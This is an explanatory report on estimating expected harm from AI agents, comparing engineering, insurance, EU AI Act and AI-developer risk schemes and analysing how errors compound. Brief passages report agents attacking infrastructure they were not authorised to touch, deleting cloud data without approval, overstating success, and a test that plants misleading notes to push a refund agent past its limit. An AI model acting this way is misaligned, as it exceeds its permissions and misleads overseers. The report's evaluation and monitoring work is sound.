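# Expected harm from AI systems: error rate, exposure, severity and reversibility

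## What expected harm is and how it is calculated

The expected harm of an AI system is the average loss it causes over a period such as a month. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, and in many disciplines the standard technical meaning of "risk" is now a probability multiplied by a severity.

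Suppose a shop uses an AI model to handle refund requests. At first the model drafts a decision on each request, and a clerk approves or changes it. This is advisory use, in which the system recommends and a person decides whether to carry out the recommendation. Later the shop lets the same model issue the refunds itself. The system is now in autonomous use, because it carries out actions without a person approving each one. An AI system with tools that let it take actions is called an AI agent. In December 2026, the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* that Amazon's cloud business had launched agents for customer service departments that issue refunds themselves.

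Suppose the model gets 1% of refunds wrong under both arrangements. The shop may still lose more money once the clerk is gone, because the loss depends on what happens after a wrong output, and accuracy measures only how often outputs are wrong. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make this point by comparing agents with the models that banks use to score loans. A credit model produces a number, and there is usually time to review a bad number before it leads to a loss. An agent's output takes effect directly, so they argue for measuring the consequence of the action instead of the size of the estimation error.

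### From expected value to the formula

An expected value is a probability-weighted average of possible outcomes. If a refund has a 1% chance of being wrong and a wrong refund costs $200, the expected loss per refund is 0.01 × $200 + 0.99 × $0, or $2. This is a long-run average. Any one refund loses either $200 or nothing, but losses over 1,000 refunds should total about $2,000.

For most real systems, that $2,000 would be too high, because checks catch some of the errors and staff can reverse some of the others. A calculation that accounts for both has six factors.

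| Symbol | Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Exposure | Number of consequential actions the system proposes or takes | Actions per period |
| p | Error rate | Share of the proposed actions that are wrong | Share between 0 and 1 |
| q | Pass-through probability | Chance that a wrong action takes effect before a person or a safeguard stops it | Probability |
| u | Reversibility | Chance that someone undoes a wrong action that took effect, in time to avoid the full loss | Probability |
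| S | Severity | Loss from a wrong action that takes effect and that nobody undoes | Dollars (or another measure of loss) per action |
| C | Repair cost | Loss that remains when someone does undo it, including the work of undoing | Same unit as S |

A consequential action is a step that changes something outside the system, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file. Interception means stopping a wrong action before it takes effect, which happens with probability 1 − q.

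The three rates have different denominators, which are easy to get wrong. The error rate p is a share of all proposed actions, q is a share of the wrong actions, and u is a share of the wrong actions that got through. A reviewer who rejects 5% of all refunds may still have a q close to 1 if most of the refunds she rejects are correct.

Separating p from q also means testing them separately. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, illustrates this with an invented refund agent. Testers plant misleading notes among the documents that the agent reads, and in 3 of 20 trials the agent attempts a refund above its limit. That result concerns the model's errors. To learn whether such an attempt would pay out, the testers force 60 over-limit attempts against a check that runs on the server, outside the model's control. None succeeds. The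 misleading notes still produce attempts, so the model is no better than before, and the low pass-through comes from the check. (Even zero out of 60 leaves room for a true rate of up to about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence.)

Srivastava also requires every rate to be stated with its unit of exposure. Suppose an agent makes five tool calls to settle each refund, such as looking up an order or sending a payment. At an error rate of 1% per refund, the estimate for 1,000 refunds is 10 errors. Multiplying that 1% by the 5,000 tool calls instead would wrongly give 50.

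### One month of refunds

The numbers in this case are invented, but the type of error is common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated airline customer-service tasks, where the agents could issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation.

The shop's model proposes 1,000 refunds a month, and 1% of them are wrong:

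N × p = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong refunds

Checks stop half of those before any money moves:

N × p × q = 10 × 0.5 = 5 wrong refunds that take effect

Staff manage to undo 8 in 10 of the wrong refunds that got through, at a cost of $5 each. The others cost the full $200. The average loss for each error that takes effect is therefore

(1 − u) × S + u × C = 0.2 × $200 + 0.8 × $5 = $40 + $4 = $44

and the expected harm for the month is 5 × $44 = $220. Counting the refunds one by one gives the same answer: four cost $5 each, one costs $200, and the sum is $220.

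With several kinds of action, the shop repeats the calculation for each kind and adds the results:

Expected harm = the sum over kinds of action of N × p × q × [(1 − u) × S + u × C]

Doubling N, p or q doubles the expected harm, so removing the checks (q = 1) would raise the total from $220 to $440. Reversibility changes the average loss per error by moving errors from the expensive outcome to the cheap one. If staff could undo 9 in 10 errors instead of 8, the average loss would drop from $44 to $24.50 and the month's total to $122.50. If they could undo none, the total would be $1,000. If they could undo all of them, it would still be $25, because they would have to repair five errors at $5 each.

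### Why the sum runs over kinds of action

Using a single error rate, exposure, severity and reversibility for the whole system, instead of calculating the sum, can produce a badly wrong estimate of expected harm.

Suppose the shop's agent also deletes customer records on request, 50 times a month. It gets 4% of these deletions wrong, or two a month on average. No check stops these errors, nobody can restore the records, and each error costs $2,000, so the expected harm from deletions is $4,000 a month. Adding the $220 from refunds brings the total to $4,220.

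Averaging each factor over all 1,050 actions gives an error rate of about 1.1%, a pass-through probability of 52%, a reversibility of 76% and a severity of $286. Deletions have little effect on these averages because they are less than 5% of the agent's work. With the repair cost still at $5, the formula gives roughly $450, about a ninth of the true figure. The arithmetic is correct, but averaging each factor separately ignores the fact that the costly actions are also the ones that no check stops and nobody can undo.

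To use averages correctly, the shop would have to take q over the wrong actions only, u over the wrong actions that took effect, and S over the errors that nobody undid. That requires the figures for each kind of action, so the shop might as well calculate the harm from each kind and add the results. How finely to divide the kinds is a matter of judgement. A $20 refund and a $5,000 refund may belong in different rows, particularly if only the large one needs a manager's approval. The same distortion can occur within a single row when the errors that the checks miss tend to be the worst ones.

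As Srivastava notes, the expected losses in the rows can be added even when the failures are linked, provided that no loss is counted twice. One software fault might spoil both refunds and deletions on the same day, but the average monthly loss would still be the sum of the two averages. The link does affect how bad the worst month can get.

### Rates and counts, advice and action

An error rate is the share of actions that go wrong. Harm accumulates with the number of errors that take effect in a period, and this number can move in the opposite direction from the rate. If a shop's AI vendor halves the model's error rate while the shop has the model process ten times as many refunds, the model makes five times as many errors.

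The number of harmful incidents can also change while the error rate and volume stay the same. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) give the example of a lender whose model decides 1,000 credit applications a month, with some failure in 3% of them and an average loss of $50,000 when a failure does harm. They assume that 85% of failures go through in a nearly automatic process, which makes 25.5 harmful incidents a month and an expected loss of $1,275,000. With human review of the larger approvals, they assume 15% go through, which makes 4.5 incidents and an expected loss of $225,000. The example shows how much expected harm can depend on q, the share of failures that go through, but because the percentages are assumptions, it isn't evidence of how well human reviewers perform.

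If the clerk was the only check, her departure raises q to 1, and the same 1% error rate costs the shop twice as much. N may also grow, since her working hours no longer limit how many refunds go out, and u may fall if nobody notices the errors until it is too late to reverse the payment. Rabanser and colleagues describe the reviewer as a backstop and credit this role for the wide use of AI coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

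The same product can serve both kinds of use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in above 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so they were still supervising it, but by stepping in during the work instead of approving actions beforehand. That kind of supervision stops an error only if the user steps in quickly enough.

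A person's approval doesn't guarantee a low q either. If a clerk clicks "approve" on every draft without reading it, the review stops no errors. The shop's use of the system would still be nominally advisory, but its expected harm would be the same as with autonomous use.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out benefits and the cost of safeguards. In the refund case, the checks cut expected harm from $440 to $220 a month, so a shop that pays a clerk more than $220 a month purely to catch these errors spends more than it saves. In the lender's case, review avoids $1,050,000 in expected losses, which is more than the $100,000 a month that Srivastava and Sah suppose it costs. The formula also lacks a baseline. Clerks make mistakes too, and if theirs cost more than the model's, using the model would reduce harm.

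A single total also doesn't show who bears the loss. The shop loses money when the model wrongly pays a refund, and the customer does when it wrongly refuses one, but a $200 loss counts the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so minimizing expected deaths means choosing the first option and concentrating the risk on one person, which many people would consider unfair.

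S and C can be added only if they are in the same unit, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert between an exposed customer record, a lost dollar and a breach of the rules. An analyst who agrees with them can keep a separate total for each type of harm, but will no longer have a single number to compare.

Expected harm also doesn't show how much outcomes vary around the average. A shop that loses about $220 every month has an expected harm of $220 a month, and so does a shop that almost always loses nothing but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing $220,000, which might close it.

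The calculation starts from errors, so it misses harm that involves no error. Srivastava treats two kinds of such harm separately from the main calculation: misuse, and harm from a system that does exactly what its owner intended. If the shop's refund policy is unfair, a model that applies it perfectly has an error rate of zero, but the customers still lose their money.

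## How engineers, insurers and AI rules divide risk into factors

Engineers and insurers were breaking risk into factors long before AI agents existed, and most terms in the expected-harm formula have counterparts in their methods. These methods differ in which factors they include and in whether they measure them in real units or rank them on a scale. Recent rules for AI name many of the same factors but leave people to judge how to weigh them.

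### Machines and cars

A factory press can crush a hand. Its maker can add a safeguard, such as a light beam that stops the press when a hand crosses it, but the safeguard can also fail, so the maker has to decide how reliable it must be. The international standard for such decisions is ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (fourth edition, 2023). An annex contains a risk graph, a decision tree with two branches at each of three steps.

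The reference guide *ISO 12100:2010* defines two levels each for severity, exposure and avoidance. Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury, such as a bruise, and S2 for a normally irreversible one, such as amputation or death. Exposure is F1 if people are near the hazard seldom or briefly, and F2 if they are there often or for long periods. Avoidance is P1 if a person could escape under specific conditions, for example by seeing the danger in time to react, and P2 if escape is scarcely possible. Each combination of ratings leads to one of five performance levels, from a (the lowest requirement) to e (the highest).

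Suppose a worker loads the press by hand every few seconds, and it closes too fast for anyone to pull back. She could lose a hand (S2), is exposed all day (F2) and could hardly escape (P2), so the safeguard needs level e. If the press closed slowly enough for her to pull her hand away (P1), level d would be enough. If it closed fast but too lightly to do more than bruise her (S1), level c would be enough. Across the whole graph, changing the answer on exposure or avoidance moves the required level by one and changing the answer on severity moves it by two, so whether an injury normally heals counts for as much as the other two answers together.

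A performance level is a limit on how often the safeguard may fail dangerously. The limit is one such failure in 10,000 hours of operation at level a, and one in 10 million hours at level e. The encyclopedia article *ISO 13849* warns against using the graph to assess risk because the graph gives a performance level, not the size of the risk.

In effect, the graph runs the expected-harm formula backwards. The designer starts from the exposure and the possible injury and works out how rarely the safeguard may fail. The refund shop could do the same in dollars. If it will tolerate an expected loss of $100 a month on 1,000 refunds, and each wrong refund that takes effect costs $44 on average, then

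p × q ≤ $100 / (1,000 × $44) ≈ 0.0023

With an error rate of 1%, q can be at most 0.23, so the checks have to stop at least 77% of the wrong refunds. In the earlier example they stopped half.

The graph has no branch for how often the machine does something dangerous, which the sensor manufacturer Leuze lists as one of four parameters of machine risk, along with severity, exposure and the possibility of avoiding injury. A related standard, IEC 62061, does include it. The designer ranks the frequency of exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the difficulty of avoiding it, then adds the three ranks to get a class. In an example from the automation company Pilz's *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, ranks of 4, 3 and 5 give a class of 12, which the designer then combines with a separate rank for severity. According to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, death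 or an irreversible injury like the loss of an eye or arm gets 4 points for severity.

Car makers use a different standard, ISO 26262, with a similar structure. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, it has four classes of severity, from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones; five classes of exposure; and four classes of controllability, which is how well the driver could keep the situation from causing harm. The assessor rates a failure in a particular driving situation on all three. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road in the dark. Someone could die, and the driver can do little because she can't see the next bend. On a lit city street, the same failure would be easier to control and would lead to a lower safety level.

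"Exposure" here means how often drivers are in the situation, such as driving on dark country roads. The headlights' failure rate isn't part of exposure or any other input to the classification, because the resulting safety level determines how much the maker must do to keep dangerous failures rare.

Controllability is the closest counterpart to the pass-through probability q, since a driver who brakes in time stops a fault from becoming an accident. The rating counts only the driver's ability, not the car's own electronics, so it is harder to assign once the car does some of the driving. The US road-safety agency NHTSA has used the standard's first phase to derive safety requirements for automated lane centering, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. How controllable a steering fault is in such a car depends on whether the driver is still watching the road, much as the shop's clerk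 is a safeguard only if she reads the drafts.

### Scores that multiply ranks

Some workplace methods assign a number to each factor and multiply. Kinney and Wiruth (1976), in *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management*, a report for the US Naval Weapons Center, built on earlier work by William Fine, and the method now carries the names Fine and Kinney:

Risk score = likelihood × exposure × consequence

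Likelihood runs from 0.1 for something virtually unthinkable to 10 for something almost certain. The barrier manufacturer Boplan's *How to conduct a risk assessment using the Kinney method* gives a likelihood of 6 to a forklift hitting a pedestrian in a warehouse with no barriers or floor markings. If pedestrians and forklifts cross paths daily, exposure also scores 6. A single death scores 15, so the total is 6 × 6 × 15 = 540. When the total is above 400, the method recommends considering whether to stop the operation.

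These numbers are not proportional to the quantities they represent. On Kinney and Wiruth's consequence scale, damage of over $100 scores 1 and damage of over $10 million scores 100. A loss 100,000 times larger gets a score only 100 times higher, so the method gives large losses much less weight than an expected-value calculation would.

The risk priority number has the same weakness in a purer form. It comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways that each part of a product or process can fail. They rank every failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection, with a high detection rank for failures that are hard to catch, and multiply:

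Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

One fault in an AI agent might have ranks of 9, 2 and 2, and another might have ranks of 3, 4 and 3. Both products are 36. To compare the risks themselves, an analyst needs to know what the ranks stand for. The figures below are invented, but they fit the ranks because the first fault has a larger loss and smaller values for the other two quantities.

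| | First fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 |
| Loss per fault that takes effect | $50,000 | $50 |
| Actions with the fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Faults that the checks miss | 5% | 10% |
| Expected loss per 100,000 actions | $25,000 | $500 |

In 100,000 actions, the first fault occurs 10 times and gets through 0.5 times on average, while the second occurs 100 times and gets through 10 times. If a severity of 9 stands for $50,000, the first fault still costs $25,000, which is 50 times as much as the second. If a severity of 9 stood for $900, the first fault would cost $450, slightly less than the second. Both faults score 36 in either case, so the analyst can't use the score to decide which to fix first.

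Ranks show only order, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. Multiplying ranks makes steps at the bottom of a scale matter more than steps at the top. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while going from 9 to 10 raises it by 11%, even though the last step on a severity scale may be the difference between an injury and a death. In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ranks and puts severity first.

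A table can still give different risks the same rating. In the ISO 13849-1 graph, a frequent bruise that nobody can avoid and a rare, avoidable amputation both lead to level c. The standards committee chose to treat these two alike, whereas the two scores of 36 are equal only because their factors happen to have the same product.

Adding ranks, as IEC 62061 does, puts risks in the right order if every step on every scale stands for the same multiple, such as tenfold, though real scales are seldom that even. Addition works in that case because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents.

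Ranks are practical because a team can quickly agree that one failure is worse and more common than another, even without data on either. If one failure ranks at least as high as another on every scale, the order is clear without any multiplication. Scores become unreliable when one failure ranks higher on some scales and lower on others, which is when people most want a calculation to decide the order.

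### What insurers measure

Insurers multiply too, but their factors have units. An insurer divides the number of claims by the amount of exposure to get the frequency, and divides the total paid by the number of claims to get the severity. The product is the expected claims cost per unit of exposure:

(claims / exposure) × (losses / claims) = losses / exposure

Insurers call the unit of exposure the exposure base. In car insurance it is usually one car insured for one year, and in American workers' compensation it is usually $100 of payroll. If 10,000 insured car-years produce 500 claims that cost $2 million in total, the frequency is 0.05 claims per car-year, the severity is $4,000 per claim and the expected cost is $200 per car-year. An insurer that adds another 1,000 similar cars for a year can expect another $200,000 in claims. A risk priority number can't be used to predict costs this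 way because its points have no monetary value.

In the refund case, the exposure base would be one refund. Five wrong refunds in 1,000 take effect and cost $220 in total, so the frequency is 0.005, the severity is $44 and the expected cost is 22 cents per refund. These figures match the formula but combine several of its factors. The frequency is p × q, and the severity is the whole bracket, (1 − u) × S + u × C.

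That is enough to set a price while conditions stay the same, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of a change. A frequency of 0.005 could come from a model that errs 1% of the time with checks that stop half the errors, or from a model that errs 0.5% of the time with no checks. If the shop dismisses the clerk who does the checking, the cost doubles in the first case and stays the same in the second, and the shop can't tell from the claims history which case it is in. Errors that someone caught or cheaply repaired may never become claims, so the records also omit the near misses that would show how many errors the safeguards stop.

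### What the EU AI Act names

Annex III of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to the list if it falls within an area the annex already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already listed. Article 7 sets no threshold in deaths or euros for this comparison.

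To make the comparison, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria in Article 7(2). Several correspond closely to factors in the formula. One is how much people use the system or are likely to use it, which resembles N. Another covers the system's autonomy and whether a human can override a harmful decision, which resembles q. A third covers the intensity of the harm and the number of people it could affect, which belongs to S. The criteria don't include the error rate, although the Commission must consider harm the system has already caused and documented concerns about the likelihood of more.

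Two of the criteria have no symbol in the formula but can change its values. One is whether the people affected depend on the outcome and can't reasonably opt out. The other is whether they are vulnerable because of, for example, their age, knowledge or economic circumstances. A wrongly stopped benefit payment does more damage to a person without savings, so S is higher. Someone who doesn't know how to appeal is less likely to get the decision corrected, so u is lower.

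The Commission must also consider whether an outcome is easy to correct or reverse, given the technical means available. But under the law, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Those are the same harms that make a use eligible for the list, so the law comes close to setting u at zero for any harm that matters to the decision.

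Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's ethnic origin, and the bank reverses the refusal a week later. In the formula, only the repair cost would remain, because the bank undid the wrong action. Under Article 7(2), the refusal would not be easily reversible, even with the quick correction, because it affected the right to non-discrimination. The reversibility criterion could still count in favor of a system whose wrong outputs are corrected before they harm anyone's rights or health, but in such cases it overlaps with the criterion on human override.

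The rule prevents a company from arguing that serious harms are minor because an appeals office exists. It also removes the distinction between a week-long refusal and a lifelong injury, so the Commission would have to account for that difference under the intensity criterion.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, amended many parts of the AI Act but not Article 7. It also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

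### What AI developers name

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists considerations for deciding how much weight to give a possible harm. They include the probability that an action leads to harm at all, the severity of the harm, and its breadth, meaning how many people it affects. Severity includes reversibility. The list is meant to guide judgement about a particular request, and Anthropic assigns no numbers or weights.

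The probability in this list covers more than an error rate, because a model may correctly answer a request for information that could be dangerous and still contribute to harm, depending on why the user asked. Anthropic also treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that another person freely causes with its help, and holds uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones. An expected-harm calculation makes neither distinction, because a dollar lost counts the same however it was lost.

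OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which model capabilities to follow most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable".

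The last criterion covers harms that are "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". A harm that strikes at once qualifies even if people could later repair some of the damage. In both cases, nobody has a good opportunity to limit the harm once it has started. OpenAI said it tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category partly because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in capabilities could be irremediable.

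A risk must meet all five criteria, so high frequency can't make up for low severity. Probability plays only a small role, because "plausible" requires an identifiable causal path to the harm but no minimum likelihood. OpenAI considers likelihood and safeguards later, when it decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

Unlike the formula, both companies' lists compare the harm with what would happen without the model. Anthropic's list includes the counterfactual impact of an action, such as whether the information is freely available anyway, and OpenAI's "net new" criterion has a similar purpose.

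Version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, still appears to be the current text. In an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would change the framework after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the highest threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It sets a lower threshold, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and describes remaining risk by the scale and probability of harm, without a separate term for reversibility.

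### Is reversibility a separate factor?

ISO 13849-1, Anthropic and the US Bureau of Indian Affairs all treat reversibility as part of severity. The Bureau's hazard scale, for example, places "reversible illness" in the third of four severity categories. Article 7(2) and OpenAI's framework mention reversibility separately.

For injuries, there is a strong case for including reversibility in severity. Losing a finger is worse than cutting one largely because the loss is permanent, so an assessor could hardly rate the two without considering permanence. Treating reversibility as a separate factor can also lead to double counting. A bruise, for example, would get a low severity rating because it heals, and then a second reduction because it is reversible.

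For digital actions, it makes more sense to assess severity and reversibility separately. If an agent deletes a shop's customer records, losing them permanently might cost the shop $2,000, whether or not it has a backup. The backup raises the chance of avoiding that loss, and the shop can buy one without changing the agent or the records. An assessor who enters only a single severity figure that combines both factors can't show what the backup is worth.

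The choice makes no difference to the total if the assessor is consistent. A wrong refund costs $44 on average whether the shop records that single figure or records S = $200, C = $5 and u = 0.8, but only the second version shows what the shop would gain by undoing more of its errors. The formula therefore uses u only for corrections that someone makes, such as recovering a payment. S accounts for natural healing, such as a broken arm mending, because that happens whether or not anyone reverses the action that caused the injury.

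OpenAI's criterion suggests using irreversibility differently, as a condition that puts a risk in a special category. The argument for this is that some losses would leave nobody able to continue, which an average doesn't show. The drawback is that a risk either meets the condition or doesn't, so damage that people could repair only at ruinous cost may be classed with damage they could repair in an afternoon. The classification then depends heavily on how the assessor interprets a word like "feasible".

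### The schemes in the formula's terms

The table matches each scheme to the nearest factors in the formula. The matches are approximate, particularly for exposure, because N is the number of actions a system takes, while exposure in the machine and car standards is how often people are in a dangerous situation.

| Scheme | N | p | q | S | u | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 risk graph | Frequency and duration of exposure | None | Possibility of avoidance | Slight or serious injury | Inside severity | How often the hazardous event occurs |
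| IEC 62061 | Frequency of exposure | Probability of the hazardous event | Difficulty of avoidance | Severity rank | Inside severity | Losses in real units |
| ISO 26262 | Time in the driving situation | None | Controllability by the driver | Injury class | None | Failure rate as an input; correction after the event |
| Fine–Kinney score | Exposure | Inside likelihood | Inside likelihood | Consequence | None | Separate terms for interception and undoing |
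| Insurer's frequency × severity | Exposure base | Inside frequency | Inside frequency | Average claim | Inside average claim | Errors that never became claims |
| Risk priority number | None | Occurrence | Detection | Severity | None | Number of actions; undoing |
| Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act | Extent of use | None; past harm and its likelihood come closest | Autonomy and human override | Intensity and number of people | Separate, but not for harm to health, safety or rights | Error rate; weights for the criteria |
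| Anthropic's constitution | None | Inside probability of harm | Inside probability of harm | Severity and breadth | Inside severity | Number of actions; weights for the factors |
| OpenAI's five criteria | None | A plausible path to harm | None | Threshold for severe harm | "Irremediable", as one of two alternatives | Frequency; interception, which OpenAI assesses later |

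## Error rates and how errors add up

Several of the schemes in the table above have no term for p, the share of a system's proposed actions that are wrong. Analysts usually have to estimate p for an AI system from tests, and a published error rate is often a share of something other than actions.

### Units of error

An error rate needs a unit, such as an answer, an action, a task or an hour. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, takes 50 actions to complete a task and finishes two tasks an hour. Its error rate can also be given as an average of one error an hour, or as about 40% of tasks containing at least one error.

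An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, in which an AI monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 0.063% of tasks, and milder misbehavior, such as overstating success, in 13.62%. The second rate is more than 200 times the first, although both come from the same model doing the same tasks.

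*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes step accuracy, which measures whether an individual step is right, from task accuracy, which requires every step so far to be right. If a model has a running total of 12 that should be 11, and it correctly adds 5 to get 17, the new step is right but the task has already failed.

### Failing a task and doing harm

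An agent that gives up on a refund has failed at its task but hasn't moved any money. Another agent might complete the task by taking the money from an account it had no permission to use. A benchmark that grades only completion would score the second agent higher.

In an OpenAI test, failing at the task and taking a harmful action were almost completely separate. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark where agents attack a vulnerable program to capture a hidden string of text, or flag, and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no authorization to attack. GPT-6 Astra captured the proper flag in only 1.3% of attempts but never attacked the planted one. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the forbidden infrastructure in 55.4% of attempts. In an updated version of the test, Sol's attacks succeeded in 53.0% of cases, so a grader that accepted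 either flag would have scored it far above Astra.

An analyst who uses a task-failure rate as p, the probability of a wrong action, counts every abandoned task as a wrong action and misses the wrong actions in tasks that succeeded. Failing a task can still cause a loss, for example when a bill goes unpaid.

### The chance of at least one error

If a step goes wrong with probability p, it goes right with probability 1 − p. Suppose the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n steps go right is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is

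1 − (1 − p)^n

If each task has an error probability of p = 1% and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in n = 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The expected number of errors is n × p = 1.

| Steps | Chance of at least one error, p = 1% | Expected errors, p = 1% | Chance of at least one error, p = 0.1% | Expected errors, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
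| 100 | 63% | 1 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 | 63% | 1 |

A system that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, makes an average of one error per run. It has a 37% chance of making no errors, a 37% chance of making exactly one, and a 26% chance of making two or more. The average is still one because the runs with several errors offset the runs with none.

The expected-harm formula uses the expected number of errors, N × p. The chance of at least one error matters when a single mistake spoils the whole job, as in a long calculation. Calculating that chance from N and p alone requires the steps to be independent, but N × p is correct even when they aren't. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong in 1% of its 100-step runs and makes no errors in the rest. The expected number of errors per run is still 1, but the chance of at least one is only 1%.

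Turned around, the calculation gives the longest task that a system can finish without error at a chosen success rate s. In this section's notation, the result that Sinha and colleagues derive is

n ≈ ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

With an error rate of 1% per step, a task can run about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it can run about 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score from 99% to 99.9%.

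### When the system corrects itself

The last calculation assumes that the system never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes a share r of its errors, the chance that at least one error remains after n steps falls to

1 − (1 − p × (1 − r))^n

With r = 90%, the 63% in the example becomes 9.5%.

A correction's place in the expected-harm formula depends on when it happens. If the model rereads a refund and fixes the amount before submitting it, it never proposes the wrong action, so p is lower. If it notices the error after the money has gone and cancels the payment, p stays the same, but the correction counts toward u, the chance of undoing an error, and leaves a repair cost. A benchmark that checks only the final state can't distinguish these cases. It would also give full marks to an agent that deleted the wrong file and restored it from a backup, even though a user without a backup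 would have lost the file.

### Errors that follow earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant during a long task. They chose a task simple enough to need no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

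All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is too high for a model that was nearly perfect on the first step.

The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but they still made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained errors.

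Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may make models aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the earlier text. It may also be because their input no longer includes their reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's current models also reason before they answer, so the effect may be smaller in today's agents than in the models that first showed it.

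When one mistake makes later ones more likely, the expected number of errors rises more than the chance of having any. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterward. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is still 63%, but the expected number rises from 1 to about 2.5. An analyst who measured the per-step error rate on short tasks would underestimate the expected harm by more than half.

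The same researchers tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the error rate was constant, these results imply about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. Both models date from 2025. Adding numbers from a list is much easier than most of what agents do.

### Long tasks and METR's time horizons

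Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives an estimate of 4 minutes for GPT-4.

METR's original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first results, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that success may fall with task length because an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Survival analysts call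 this chance the hazard rate.

If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. This predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasonably close to the measured 15. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for the same model.

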